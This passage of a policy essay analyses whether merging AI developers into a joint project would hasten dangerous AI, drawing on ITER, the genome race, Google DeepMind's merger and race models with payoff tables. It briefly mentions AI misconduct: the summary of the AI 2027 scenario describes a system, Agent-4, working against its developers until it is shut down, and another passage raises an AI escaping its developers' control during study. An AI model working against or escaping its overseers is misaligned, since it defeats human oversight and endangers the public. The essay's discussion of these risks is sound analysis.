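ITER's organisation also caused delays. Its members supply the reactor's parts, and Hackaday's *ITER Dreams and the Practical Reality of Making Nuclear Fusion Work* (2023) compares the results to the troubles of Boeing's 787 airliner, for which subcontractors around the world worked from incomplete specifications. At that time ITER planned to start using deuterium and tritium in 2035, but it has since moved the date to 2039. If nine governments paid for an AI project, each would likewise demand a share of the work.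 Chips are easier to combine than reactor parts, but deciding where to put data centres would probably cause delays.

Nobody knows whether fusion would have arrived sooner without ITER, but people in the field have expected others to get there first. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2022), by an anonymous plasma physicist who appears to be Heninger, gave an 80% chance of fusion before 2035. The first fusion reaction to release more energy than it took in came from outside the tokamak programme. American Scientist's *Three Paths to Fusion Power* describes how the National Ignition Facility in California achieved it in 2022 by compressing a fuel capsule with lasers, a method that weapons researchers had studied to simulate nuclear explosions. This doesn't count the electricity used to power the lasers. The facility was also a large, centralised government project, so fusion needed a second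 well-funded route, but not necessarily dozens of small ones.

Cartwright (2016) reported in *An independent endeavour* that venture capitalists were by then claiming fusion didn't need billions of euros. Private investors have put about $6 billion into fusion companies, according to Knowable Magazine, and even the company Heninger thinks is closest still has to build a power plant.

### The human genome

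The Human Genome Project was a joint effort that gained a competitor halfway through. It began in 1990 with a plan to read the three billion letters of human DNA in 15 years for about $3 billion. Laboratories in the United States and Britain did most of the work, with others in France, Germany, Japan and eventually China. The laboratories divided the chromosomes among themselves and in 1996 agreed to publish new sequences within a day.

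In May 1998, the biologist Craig Venter announced that a new company, soon named Celera, would sequence the human genome in three years for no more than $300 million. Within days the Wellcome Trust, the charity paying for the British part of the public project, roughly doubled its contribution. That September, the American agencies moved the project's completion date from 2005 to 2003 and promised a rough draft by the end of 2001. Six months later they moved the draft to the spring of 2000. Celera and the public project announced their drafts together in June 2000, and the public project declared the sequence finished in April 2003.

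After Celera appeared, the public project did in less than five years what it had planned to do in seven. Competition from Celera didn't cause all of that speedup. A sister company of Celera had developed much faster sequencing machines, which it sold to both sides, and the public project would presumably have bought them anyway. If the project would otherwise have finished on time, Celera sped it up by at most two and a half years.

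A merged project therefore does seem to have been slower than necessary without competition. But competition saved less time than in the patent-race example, where a foreign rival cut a single owner's expected wait by about 40%. The public project also responded by centralising further, with most of the work concentrated in five large centres, and by publishing a draft with many gaps before the careful version it had planned. Critics of AI racing fear that competition will similarly push developers to release less careful work, with more dangerous results.

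Celera assembled its sequence partly from data produced by the public project it was racing, so its three-year schedule is weak evidence of how fast a private company would have been alone.

### Google's two laboratories

AI has had one large merger, at Google. The company had two leading AI laboratories: Google Brain, which it had started itself, and DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that it would combine them as Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis. He wrote that this would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". The new laboratory's first project was a family of models called Gemini.

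Compute was one of the reasons Google merged Brain and DeepMind. Jeff Dean, who became Google's chief scientist in the merger, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that he had written a one-page memo arguing against splitting the company's chips, people and ideas among separate language-model efforts.

Google released the first Gemini models in December 2023, less than eight months after announcing the merger of Google Brain and DeepMind. The strongest version reached the public in February 2024 and roughly matched GPT-4, which was then 11 months old. Gemini 2.5 Pro led several public rankings in March 2025, and Gemini 3 did so again that November. Google remained one of the leading developers in 2026 but did not gain a clear lead over OpenAI and Anthropic.

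Google therefore closed a gap of about 11 months in about a year. If the two laboratories had equal amounts of compute, merging them doubled what each had, which by the earlier formulas would account for three to six months of the catching up. About half would then be due to other causes, such as the spread of OpenAI's methods and Google's heavy spending on new chips. The actual split of compute between the laboratories isn't public, and Google might have given most of its chips to one of them even without a merger.

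The reorganisation took longer than building the first model. In April 2024, a year after the announcement, Google moved more of its model-building teams from its research division into Google DeepMind. The teams and Google DeepMind already belonged to the same company, used the same kind of chips and had the same chief executive.

An international project would have none of those advantages. Pichai could order the merger, but nine governments and several companies would have to negotiate one, agree on who owns the results, and decide which foreign researchers could see which secrets. Researchers who disliked the new arrangement would have more reason to leave. Google also merged its laboratories to compete, and the new one was trying to catch up with OpenAI, so its record shows how fast a pooled laboratory can go while rivals are competing with it. A joint project of all the leading developers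 would remove most of that pressure. Google may have merged because it was behind, and companies that are behind often catch up by copying, with or without a merger.

### Whether scaling is a known route

If Levin and Maas are right, the effect of a crash programme on AI depends on whether the field has reached the "runway", the point at which the route to AGI is known. In 2020 they thought it probably hadn't, though they considered it possible that AGI needed only larger versions of existing models. They reasoned that if the route were clear, somebody would be paying for it. Five technology companies each had research budgets of more than $10 billion, but no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year.

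By that test, the field has since reached the runway. Epoch AI projected that worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres was heading for $1 trillion in 2026, compared with the $80 billion a year that Levin and Maas took as the scale of a Manhattan Project. But the test measures what investors believe, and they may be paying for products they can sell next year. Governments have also misjudged how close AGI was. DARPA, the American military's research agency, spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on what Levin and Maas regard as an attempt at AGI, with a very primitive idea of what it would take.

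Levin and Maas also suggest checking how well researchers can predict the results of spending more. In AI, these predictions have improved a great deal. Whitfill and colleagues could fit one slope to the relation between compute and the length of task a model can do, though from only two families of models. Progress in training methods is harder to plan. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is the best-known argument that more investment will be enough for AGI. *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* disputes his further claim that the state will take over AI research. It lists the gains he expects, which include a hundredfold increase in compute, but also algorithms a hundred times more efficient and a further ten- to hundredfold gain from learning to use models better. A government can buy the compute, but it can only pay people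 to look for the other gains. The best use of chips can also change quickly, as it did when OpenAI trained GPT-5 on less compute than its predecessor.

Whether pooling speeds up progress also depends on the capability being pursued. Levin and Maas say that problems with quick feedback suit a crash programme better than those that need slow physical trials. An AI system learning to break into computers gets feedback at once, while one learning to run a biology laboratory may wait weeks. Scaling present methods may therefore be a known way to reach dangerous hacking ability even if it isn't a known way to reach AGI, and the objection to merging applies to whichever danger comes first.

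A merger of AI developers would not repeat the Manhattan Project's increase in resources. Levin and Maas imagine a sprint with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects, more than private companies could afford. Companies now spend more than that on their own, and merging the five leading developers would give the new project about 3.5 times the compute of the largest. One commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's essay also contrasts AI with the Manhattan Project, noting that AI companies already have strong commercial reasons to pursue AGI and capital markets that can fund it.

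Fusion suggests that a merged effort can be slow even when the route is known. The tokamak's supporters also had scaling formulas, and the new companies accept them, but those companies hope to succeed sooner because they found a way to get the same performance from a much smaller machine. A merged AI project could likewise be right that larger training runs work and still be slower than a developer with a better method. If the project were exclusive, that developer could not leave and find investors as the MIT group did, so the project would have to fund the search for better methods itself.

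## Trading an earlier arrival for a longer lead

Many supporters of merging accept that a joint project might be faster than the companies it replaced, but argue that it could gain time while AI is still fairly safe and use that time to go slowly later, when AI is dangerous and slowing down is worthwhile. Forethought makes this case most openly in its 2026 note. The larger training runs it describes, 3 or 10 times the normal size, are meant to put the project decisively ahead of its competitors, giving it more room to go slowly at crucial points. The author would "gladly trade earlier-AGI" for more control over development, including the ability to stop and start.

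If methods keep improving at their usual pace, a training run three times larger is worth about five months of progress, and one ten times larger is worth ten or eleven. Forethought thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable once AI systems are rapidly improving AI. It also wants the project to start fairly soon, because it expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and a government that could afford that might not be able to afford $10 trillion for a run ten times larger. The plan therefore gives up preparation time early to gain a lead that is useful only later.

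Brundage adds that a project far ahead of the others would make reckless developers less dangerous. A small developer that ignored safety still couldn't catch up, so it would have less reason to try. If the safety problems turned out to be harder than expected, the project could slow down and move its staff and data centres to useful applications of its existing models. But he thinks outsiders would limit how long it could wait, and the project might have to guess how close they were to catching up.

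### An example with dates

The earlier example of a merged project that waits kept the Chinese developer's date fixed, but this one lets it change. Suppose that without a merger, the first of several American companies would reach the dangerous threshold in month 36, and a Chinese developer in month 42. The American companies can't use the six-month gap to be careful, because any that paused would fall behind the others. If they merge, their joint project reaches the threshold in month 24. That one-year gain is a generous assumption for a merger of today's leading developers, and is closer to what Forethought's tenfold run would bring.

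The project then has a lead of 18 months if the Chinese developer carries on as before, or 12 months if it speeds up by six months in response. With a 12-month lead, the project can keep its system in the laboratory for a year and deploy it in month 36, when the separate companies would have reached the threshold. The world then gets dangerous AI no earlier than it would have without the project, and researchers have had a year to study the real system. If the project deploys in month 24 instead, the world loses a year of preparation.

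| Case | Leader reaches the threshold | Outsider reaches it | Longest possible study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate companies | Month 36 | Month 42 | None |
| Merged project, no faster | Month 36 | Month 42 | 6 months |
| Merged project, faster, no reaction | Month 24 | Month 42 | 18 months |
| Merged project, faster, outsider gains 6 months | Month 24 | Month 36 | 12 months |
| Merged project, faster, outsider gains 12 months | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months |

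The second row shows that merging and speeding up are separate choices. A merged project that kept its training runs at the old size would still have six months to study its system, because it would no longer have rivals at home. Speeding up adds 12 months of study if the outsider doesn't react. If the outsider gains six months, speeding up still leaves 12 fewer months to prepare but adds only six months of study. If the outsider gains a year, speeding up adds no study time, and everybody reaches the threshold a year sooner. This comparison assumes that the outsider reacts to the project's speed; if the merger alone alarmed it, the second row would look worse too.

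The example also assumes that the danger starts at deployment. But someone could steal the system during the year of study, or it could escape its developers' control during experiments. The year of study is harmless only if the project can keep the system secure throughout.

### What a month near the threshold is worth

In a footnote to its newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* favours having more time after AI systems can do research, because the author expects far more labour to go into safety from then on. The author thinks these AI researchers needn't be perfectly aligned with human values, because if they were only about as capable as people, developers could control them or pay them much as they pay human workers.

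*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023), a forum post that sets out the case for this trade without fully accepting it, describes who would benefit. Safety researchers could experiment on very powerful systems instead of guessing how they would behave. Governments, which tend to regulate in response to events, would do more once they could see what the technology does. People in general would have more time to adapt.

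Let a month of studying a dangerous-level system be worth w months of ordinary preparation. The faster project in the example gives up 12 months, so it has to study its system for 12/w months to break even with the separate companies. If w is 2, that is six months. One commenter on the post thought that time during takeoff, the period when AI advances to much greater capabilities, was 10 times more valuable for alignment research than time beforehand. At that rate five weeks of study would be enough. But the project may never pause. If it has a probability p of pausing for the whole year and otherwise doesn't pause at all, the trade pays off on average only when

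p × w > 1

Someone who thinks w is 2 therefore has to believe that the project is more likely than not to wait, while someone who accepts the commenter's figure of 10 only has to believe there is a 10% chance that it will. In support of that figure, the commenter argued that alignment research had seemed stuck before GPT-3.5 and that some of the field's early assumptions had proved wrong. These are reasons to think w is above 1, but they don't show whether it is 2 or 10.

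The value of w depends heavily on whether people can check what AI researchers produce. The forum post reports the optimistic view that evaluating alignment research is much easier than doing it, so each generation of AI can help make the next one safe. Another commenter saw no way to measure a system's abilities once it was smarter than the people testing it. If that is right, a year of study might produce many results that nobody could trust. The project would also need a research agenda for the year, or it could spend the first months of its pause writing one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends developing comprehensive agendas for using automated systems on both safety and capabilities.

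The gap in value between early and late time has probably shrunk since 2023, because AI systems already do some of the research. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments each in mid-August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, and agents had taken over much of their troubleshooting. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed a person to step in at least once. Even so, safety researchers who give up a month now lose time in which they would have had some of this help. That lowers w and makes Forethought's trade less attractive than it would have been before such agents existed.

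### Work that can't wait for the threshold

Some preparation has to be finished before the dangerous system exists. Security is the clearest case, because the project must protect the system from the day it finishes training. Brundage says that today's AI data centres are either large and insecure or secure and small, and that combining size with security will take cooperation between companies and governments, including changes to the chips. A large data centre already takes two to three years to build. If the merger brings the threshold forward from month 36 to month 24, a secure site that takes three years to build would open a year too late, however long the project's lead was.

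A legislature could also use the year of study to pass laws, but it would have to know about the system. A project without competitors has little reason to show its best system to the public, so lawmakers might see nothing that year that persuaded them to act. Releasing the system would persuade them, but outsiders could then copy some of its abilities and shorten the lead. The project would have to brief governments in enough detail to be useful without leaking its secrets.

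Slowing down itself needs preparation. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that the United States prepare now to pace the automation of AI research, and warns that the strategy will otherwise be impossible to carry out later. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a policy think tank, points out that AI capabilities might still improve much faster than today even if governments deliberately paced that automation. In that case, a court or regulator that takes two years to change its rules would face more new capabilities in those two years than it does at present, even though developers had slowed down.

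### Larger steps between models

A merged project might also give researchers less experience with intermediate models. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* argues that sudden jumps are dangerous because capabilities can overtake the safety measures designed for weaker systems. Jumps also disrupt the plan of using one generation of AI to align the next, which works best when the generations are close together. If the largest run normally grows fourfold a year, a tenfold jump equals about 20 months of growth in one step.

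The project could train models of intermediate size first, but that would use up some of the time it had gained. If each intermediate model needed 100 days of preparation and a 100-day training run, and the work couldn't overlap, each would take 200 days, more than half of the year that the project gained in the example.

Pausing can produce a jump as well. Chip factories keep working while the project studies its system, and if the project's stock of chips grew as fast as the world's did in 2025, it could triple in a year. The forum post notes that a moratorium on large training runs would create a "compute overhang", meaning unused computing power that a developer could suddenly put to work. A project that paused would therefore have to restart in small steps, which would be harder the closer the outsiders had come by then.

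The same reasoning favours an early merger over a late one. Chips held by separate companies are already a kind of overhang, because a government can pool them at any time. If it pools them now, training compute will jump while models are fairly weak, whereas if it waits for a crisis, the jump will come when AI is already close to the threshold or past it.

### How China might respond

The trade depends on when the outsider would arrive, which the project doesn't control. In Forethought's 2024 paper, Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that centralising in the West would intensify racing with China, because it would prompt China to speed up and to try harder to steal the project's models. A faster American project might instead reduce racing, they say, because a bigger lead would give the United States less reason to hurry. They think their guess could be wrong if China can't get enough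 compute to compete, or if the American merger goes surprisingly smoothly.

A merger would plausibly gain China about as much as the six months in the example. By the earlier formula, merging three equal Chinese developers would be worth about five months of progress if the methods improved no faster than before. The Chinese government could gain more by moving in chips from other uses, but American export controls limit the total. China could also skip the merger and steal the American model weights, which would erase the US lead at once. Davidson and Hadshar think a single project's weights would be harder to steal but a more tempting target, and they can't tell which effect would be larger.

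The outsider might instead reach the threshold after month 42 if the project kept its best models private and Chinese developers could no longer copy them. How much later depends on what those developers could do without copying, which the House Homeland Security Committee's findings don't show.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the idea that a country should speed up whatever the other side does, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race. An outsider's arrival date therefore depends partly on what the project does and on how others understand it. Brundage wants the early security work to be an explicit, public step towards a shared project, because other countries could mistake a secretive effort for an attempt to race ahead. He also hopes that China will eventually join. If it doesn't, he expects its chip industry to become more competitive over several years, which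 would make a compute-based lead harder to hold the longer the project lasted.

### Whether the project would stop

A project with a long lead might not use it to slow down, especially if a government set it up to beat China, as Davidson and Hadshar warn. Forethought's 2026 note has the same problem. Its case to the United States is that joining would entrench American dominance in AI, while its case to everyone else is that the project would be able to go slowly. Officials who joined for the first reason might see a year without a new model as a waste of that dominance.

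Brundage worries that a member with its own secret AI programme might vote to slow the joint project down so that it could catch up. Members who wanted a pause for safety reasons might then struggle to convince the others of their motives.

Anthropic's experience suggests that a joint project that had promised to wait at the dangerous threshold would also be under pressure to decide that it wasn't there yet. Anthropic had pledged to stop development if its safeguards fell short, and it dropped the pledge in early 2026. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped invent this kind of policy, said the old commitments had created pressure to underplay a model's capability in internal risk assessments, without much benefit to safety.

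Anthropic's other argument supports merging. According to Transformer, the company reasoned that its own restraint doesn't make the world much safer if other companies are releasing dangerous models. That reasoning wouldn't apply to a merged project with a year's lead. Its members also wouldn't lose customers to a rival by waiting, so the remaining pressure to hurry would come mainly from governments.

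### A merger in the middle of a pause

*AI 2027* (2025), a fictional forecast by a group of AI researchers and writers, has an ending that combines a merger with a delay. At the end of 2025, its leading company, an invented American developer called OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of the other companies. By the autumn of 2027, DeepCent, an invented Chinese company, is two months behind OpenBrain.

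OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them, and in October 2027 a whistleblower leaks their memo about it to the press. A committee of company leaders and government officials then votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain eventually shuts Agent-4 down and trains a weaker system whose reasoning people can read. The new system speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and by December OpenBrain has lost its lead over DeepCent.

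Meanwhile, the American president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. By February 2028 OpenBrain is ahead again, with its best system speeding up research 200-fold and DeepCent's 150-fold.

Forethought would merge the companies before pausing. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain pauses first, with a lead of only two months, and the merger makes up the time afterwards. This order loses no preparation time beforehand, because the companies don't pool their chips until there is a reason to. But it requires the government to merge six rival companies in about a month, and Google took more than a year to finish combining two laboratories it already owned. The plan also works in the story because AI systems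 do all the research in both countries, so the side with more compute pulls ahead quickly. If people still did much of the research, the extra chips might take too long to help.

China's reaction is worse than a speed-up. China fears that the United States will build an insurmountable lead, wants both sides to slow down, and considers war if that doesn't happen. DeepCent suspects that its own system is misaligned, but it can't slow down without falling further behind, so it adopts a quick fix that its staff want to believe in. The example with months 24 and 36 leaves out this reaction. A longer lead lets the developer in front be careful, but it puts more pressure on the developer behind it, which could also cause a catastrophe.

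Once OpenBrain is ahead again, its AI system lays out three strategies for the president, including a deal with China that would give both sides more time. The president decides to race and win. The earlier pause was useful because it produced a system that the story treats as safe, but the government doesn't use the regained lead to delay further.

The scenario's writers say they are not recommending the slowdown ending. It is what they thought would most likely leave people in control, starting from the moment the company discovers the problem. They endorse the choice to slow down, but there are many later choices they do not endorse. The ending shows how a merger and a pause could fit together, but it is not evidence that a real merger would work as quickly or that a few months of alignment work would be enough.

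### OpenAI's case for arriving early

The idea of giving up time early to gain time later is older than the current proposals for merging. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that many people at the company thought the safest combination was a short timeline followed by a slow takeoff. His reasons were that developers would find it easier to coordinate if AGI came soon, and that there would be less of a compute overhang, so progress after AGI would be more gradual. A gradual takeoff would give people time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.

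*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that coordination could be easier if AGI arrives sooner. In 2023 there were only a handful of frontier laboratories, all of them Western, and most accepted that AI was risky. If AGI took longer, there would be more laboratories, some of them Chinese and some perhaps less cautious.

One commenter objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. The commenter compared two possible worlds using invented odds. In the first, the technology allows a fast takeoff and alignment is hard, so humanity has a 1% chance of surviving if companies don't accelerate and no chance if they do. In the second, an overhang matters and alignment is only tricky, so acceleration raises the chance from 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, humanity's chance of survival is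 25% with acceleration and 3% without it.

With these numbers, accelerating is better if the second world has more than about a 2% chance of being the real one. This result comes almost entirely from the disputed assumption that acceleration makes survival ten times more likely there. Arguments for a faster joint project have the same problem, because a large enough guess about the value of time near the threshold will justify almost any loss of time before it.

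Since 2023, Altman's description of the technology has held up better than his argument. He wrote that the first AGI would be just a point along a continuum. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that the company later went further, saying it no longer expected a dramatic breakthrough but a series of steady improvements. Coordination hasn't gone as he hoped. A reply to his post said that ChatGPT had already greatly accelerated the race, and that short timelines help coordination only if developers work at it. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that employees of those companies were asking Washington in July 2026 to help build a plan for slowing down.

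A joint project would differ from OpenAI's plan because one organisation could decide to slow down without first persuading its domestic rivals. But it could still repeat that plan's mistake of starting larger training runs before it had a working way to stop. Brundage's proposal reduces that risk by putting security and an agreed safety plan before the pooled training runs. Forethought wants the larger runs to start soon, which leaves less time to set up a way to stop.

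## Comparing the risk of racing with the risk of arriving earlier

A joint project might be worth having even if it never used its lead to wait, because companies in a race cut corners and a project without rivals could build its AI more carefully. It is hard to judge whether that care would make up for the lost preparation time without measuring both effects in the same unit, and the natural one is the chance that an AI past the dangerous threshold causes a catastrophe.

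### How a race uses up safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this effect, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

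A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when µ is large, but when µ is small, a team can overtake a much better one by taking risks.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But in the 1/n of cases it would have won anyway, the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en), so no team can then do better by changing its own safety. Armstrong and colleagues solved two other cases in the same way.

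| What each team knows | Safety of the winning team | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ / (en) | 1 − µ / (en) |
| Only its own capability, x | x / (en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ / ((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ / e | 1 − µ / (e(n + 1)) |

Δ is the capability gap between the best team and the next best. The formulas for disaster hold while µ is below en, en − e + 1 and e respectively. Above those levels, some or all winners choose total safety. The formulas then underestimate the chance of disaster because they count safety levels above 1, so that chance has to be calculated separately.

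Fewer teams and less enmity make the race safer in most cases, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. The next table gives some values calculated from their results, with µ set at 1. The percentages are only illustrative because nobody has measured µ or e for AI.

| Race | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
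| 3 teams, e = 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

If the five teams are four American companies and one Chinese developer, merging the American companies cuts the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%, provided enmity stays at 0.5 and everyone's capability is known. If the merger makes the two countries more hostile and enmity rises to 1, the chance of disaster stays at 67%. Davidson and Hadshar's guess that centralising would intensify the race with China is therefore a serious problem for the argument that a national project would be safer. An international project that included China would reduce both the number of teams and the enmity between them.

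Merging can increase the risk when skill matters a lot. With µ at 5, e at 0.5 and teams that know only their own capability, going from five teams to two raises the risk from 1.3% to 3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the strongest of five teams is less likely to be weak than the strongest of two.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that a race is safest when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) partly reversed this finding. In its model, states that learn their rivals' capabilities compete less if they are far apart, but drastically cut safety if they are close. The first effect is usually stronger, so a race is usually less risky when all capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own. If so, a merged project with a long lead would have a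 reason to let rivals see how far ahead it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage makes victory much more likely, as it might if AI were rapidly improving AI.

### What the model leaves out

None of the payoffs in Armstrong and colleagues' model depends on when the AI arrives. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, describes capability as how quickly a company could develop AI if it took no precautions, and gives a company's expected payoff as

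(1/n) × E[s] + ((n − 1)/n) × (1 − e) × E[s]

where E[s] is the expected safety of the winner. Speed decides who wins, but an AI that arrives a year earlier is exactly as safe. Total safety is also always available to a team that will accept being slower. Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss a single team, but it would have nobody to beat, so it would choose total safety and never cause a disaster. Their model thus rules out the critics' objection from the start, since critics think that even a careful project may not know how to make its AI safe.

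A small change puts the objection in. Let q be the chance that a project taking every precaution succeeds, given what researchers know at the time. A racing team then succeeds with probability s × q. If q is the same for every team, it multiplies all the payoffs equally, so the teams choose the same s as before. A merged project that takes every precaution but arrives earlier is safer than the race when

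q early > s × q late

Suppose that racing companies give up a tenth of their safety, so s is 0.9, and that a careful project arriving on the later date would succeed 90% of the time. The race then succeeds 81% of the time. The merged project is the better choice if it still has at least an 81% chance of success after arriving earlier, so its risk of failure could almost double, from 10% to 19%. If racing companies gave up just 2% of their safety, the merged project's risk could rise only to about 12%. *Racing to the Precipice* is useful for thinking about s but not q.

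Companies that stay separate may also arrive before the later date. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race in which every side puts enormous value on being first would probably leave less time and fewer resources for alignment work. In the formula, such a race lowers both s and q late. The critics' comparison is fairest when the companies are already spending about as much as they can, so that a merger would do little to reduce the rush.

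### Races in which the players can wait

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which waiting makes the technology safer. Each of two states has a knowledge level from 1 to 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level every period. A state can deploy the most powerful version its knowledge allows, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. The most powerful version has the highest chance of winning and of causing a disaster that harms both states. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can't cause a disaster. Each state gets −1 after a disaster, 0 if it wins, and −e if its rival wins.

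Their results suggest that a long lead is safe only in some cases. If the state that is behind is very weak, or only moderately hostile, it doesn't cut corners, and the race is safer than if it caught up. If it is hostile and fairly capable, it does cut corners, because that is its only chance of winning, and the leader may respond by taking more risks. A merged American project that pulled far ahead of China would be in the safer situation only if China then had little hope of overtaking it by cutting corners.

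A little experimental evidence supports this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) states its main finding in its title. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes the rules of the same kind of game. In each round, two companies each choose either safe development, which moves them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moves them one and a half steps but adds to their risk of losing all their earnings. The race lasts at least five rounds, then has a 20% chance of ending after each round. When it ends, the company in front wins a prize.

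Let p be the chance that a company which always chooses unsafe development loses everything. The published payoffs imply that two companies that are always safe get 59 each, while two that are always unsafe get an average of 68 × (1 − p) each. Both are better off being safe together once p is above 13%. But a company whose rival is always safe gains by being unsafe until p reaches 51.5%. Between those values, the two companies race unsafely even though both would do better if neither did, and a single owner of both would choose safety. The game probably understates the danger of racing in AI, because a reckless company in it bears all the losses from its own failure. It also leaves out the effects of arriving earlier, because nothing the players do changes how long the race lasts.

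Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the danger. In one of their examples, with fairly low enmity, neither state deploys the most powerful version it can if doing so has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Below about 17%, both always deploy it. A discovery that cut the risk of deploying it from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely. If a merged project's safety methods leaked, they could have this effect on an outside developer.

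Time does reduce risk in their model, which makes it the closest of these to the critics' concern. But the same knowledge makes a state's technology both more powerful and safer, so a merger that helped states learn faster would be an improvement. Critics of merging fear that pooled compute would advance knowledge of how to build powerful AI faster than knowledge of how to control it. Testing this objection would require a model with a separate level for each kind of knowledge.

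Sharing discoveries, like merging, can stop a state that is behind from gambling. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which the leader shares some of its discoveries if the other state gives up one dangerous kind of technology. When winning is worth a lot, the deal can prevent a race only for some sizes of the gap between the two states.

### Fewer chances to fail

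In a comment on Davidson and Hadshar's essay, Aaron Scher argued that having several projects adds danger even if nobody is racing. He compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains both safe and dangerous AIs, so more projects means more draws. He thinks a misaligned AI does more harm than an aligned one does good, because attack is easier than defence. People are easy to kill or threaten, and defenders have to stop every attack. He would therefore like the world to take a misalignment risk of, for example, 5% as few times as possible.

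The arithmetic is simple if the projects fail independently. With a risk r for each of n projects, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If each project carries an independent risk r of 5%, the combined risk is 14.3% for three projects and 18.5% for four. A single project that replaced three would be safer as long as its own risk stayed below 14.3%. Lost preparation time could therefore nearly triple the risk per project before the merger increased the total risk.

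A Chinese project outside the merger doesn't change this limit if the merger doesn't affect its behavior, since it adds the same risk with or without the merger. If the merger made the Chinese project hurry and doubled its risk to 10%, the limit for the merged project would fall to 9.5%.

The calculation depends heavily on the companies' risks being independent, and Scher calls the draws only "somewhat independent". If the 5% is the chance of a mistake in a particular training run, such as a badly designed reward that nobody notices, three companies have three separate chances to make one. If it instead expresses doubt about whether present alignment methods work at all, all three companies would succeed or fail together. The total risk would then be 5% whether they merged or not, and merging would bring no reduction in risk to offset any added by arriving earlier. Companies that hire each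 other's staff and copy each other's methods probably share many of their failures.

Suppose that the three companies share one outcome with probability ρ and otherwise succeed or fail independently, and that each extra year of preparation cuts a project's risk by a fixed percentage. The right-hand columns show how large that cut would have to be for the lost time to cancel the benefit of merging. The two amounts of lost time cover most of the earlier estimates for a merger of today's leading developers.

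| ρ | Risk from three separate companies | Break-even cut if the merger arrives 6 months earlier | Break-even cut if it arrives a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.3% | 88% a year | 65% a year |
| 0.5 | 9.6% | 73% a year | 48% a year |
| 0.9 | 5.9% | 29% a year | 16% a year |
| 1 | 5.0% | Any cut | Any cut |

If failures are mostly independent, merging is the worse choice only if safety research is extraordinarily productive, but if ρ is 0.9, ordinary progress is enough to make it worse. The table assumes that the merged project takes no more care than racing companies do. If racing caused half of each company's 5% risk, the project would start from 2.5%, and with ρ at 0.9 the break-even cuts would be about 82% and 58%. When companies are likely to fail together, the case for merging therefore depends almost entirely on how much racing reduces safety.

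A merger also reduces the number of draws only if it reduces the number of dangerous systems. A project that ran three teams with different approaches, to avoid relying on one method, might still build three such systems. Each new generation of models is another draw, so a project that released them faster could produce more draws than one company did. Scher proposes a project that inspects every system carefully, uses the aligned ones for alignment research, and builds the next only when it is confident of the result.

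Scher applied the same reasoning to theft. In his made-up example, an attacker has a 50% chance of stealing the models of one central project. If the attacker splits its effort among three projects, its chance falls to 33% for each, but its chance of stealing from at least one is 70%. Hadshar, replying to another commenter who made a similar point, said the question is whether security is good enough for the risk. She expected that the US government could protect between two and five projects to a high standard.

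### When one good project is enough

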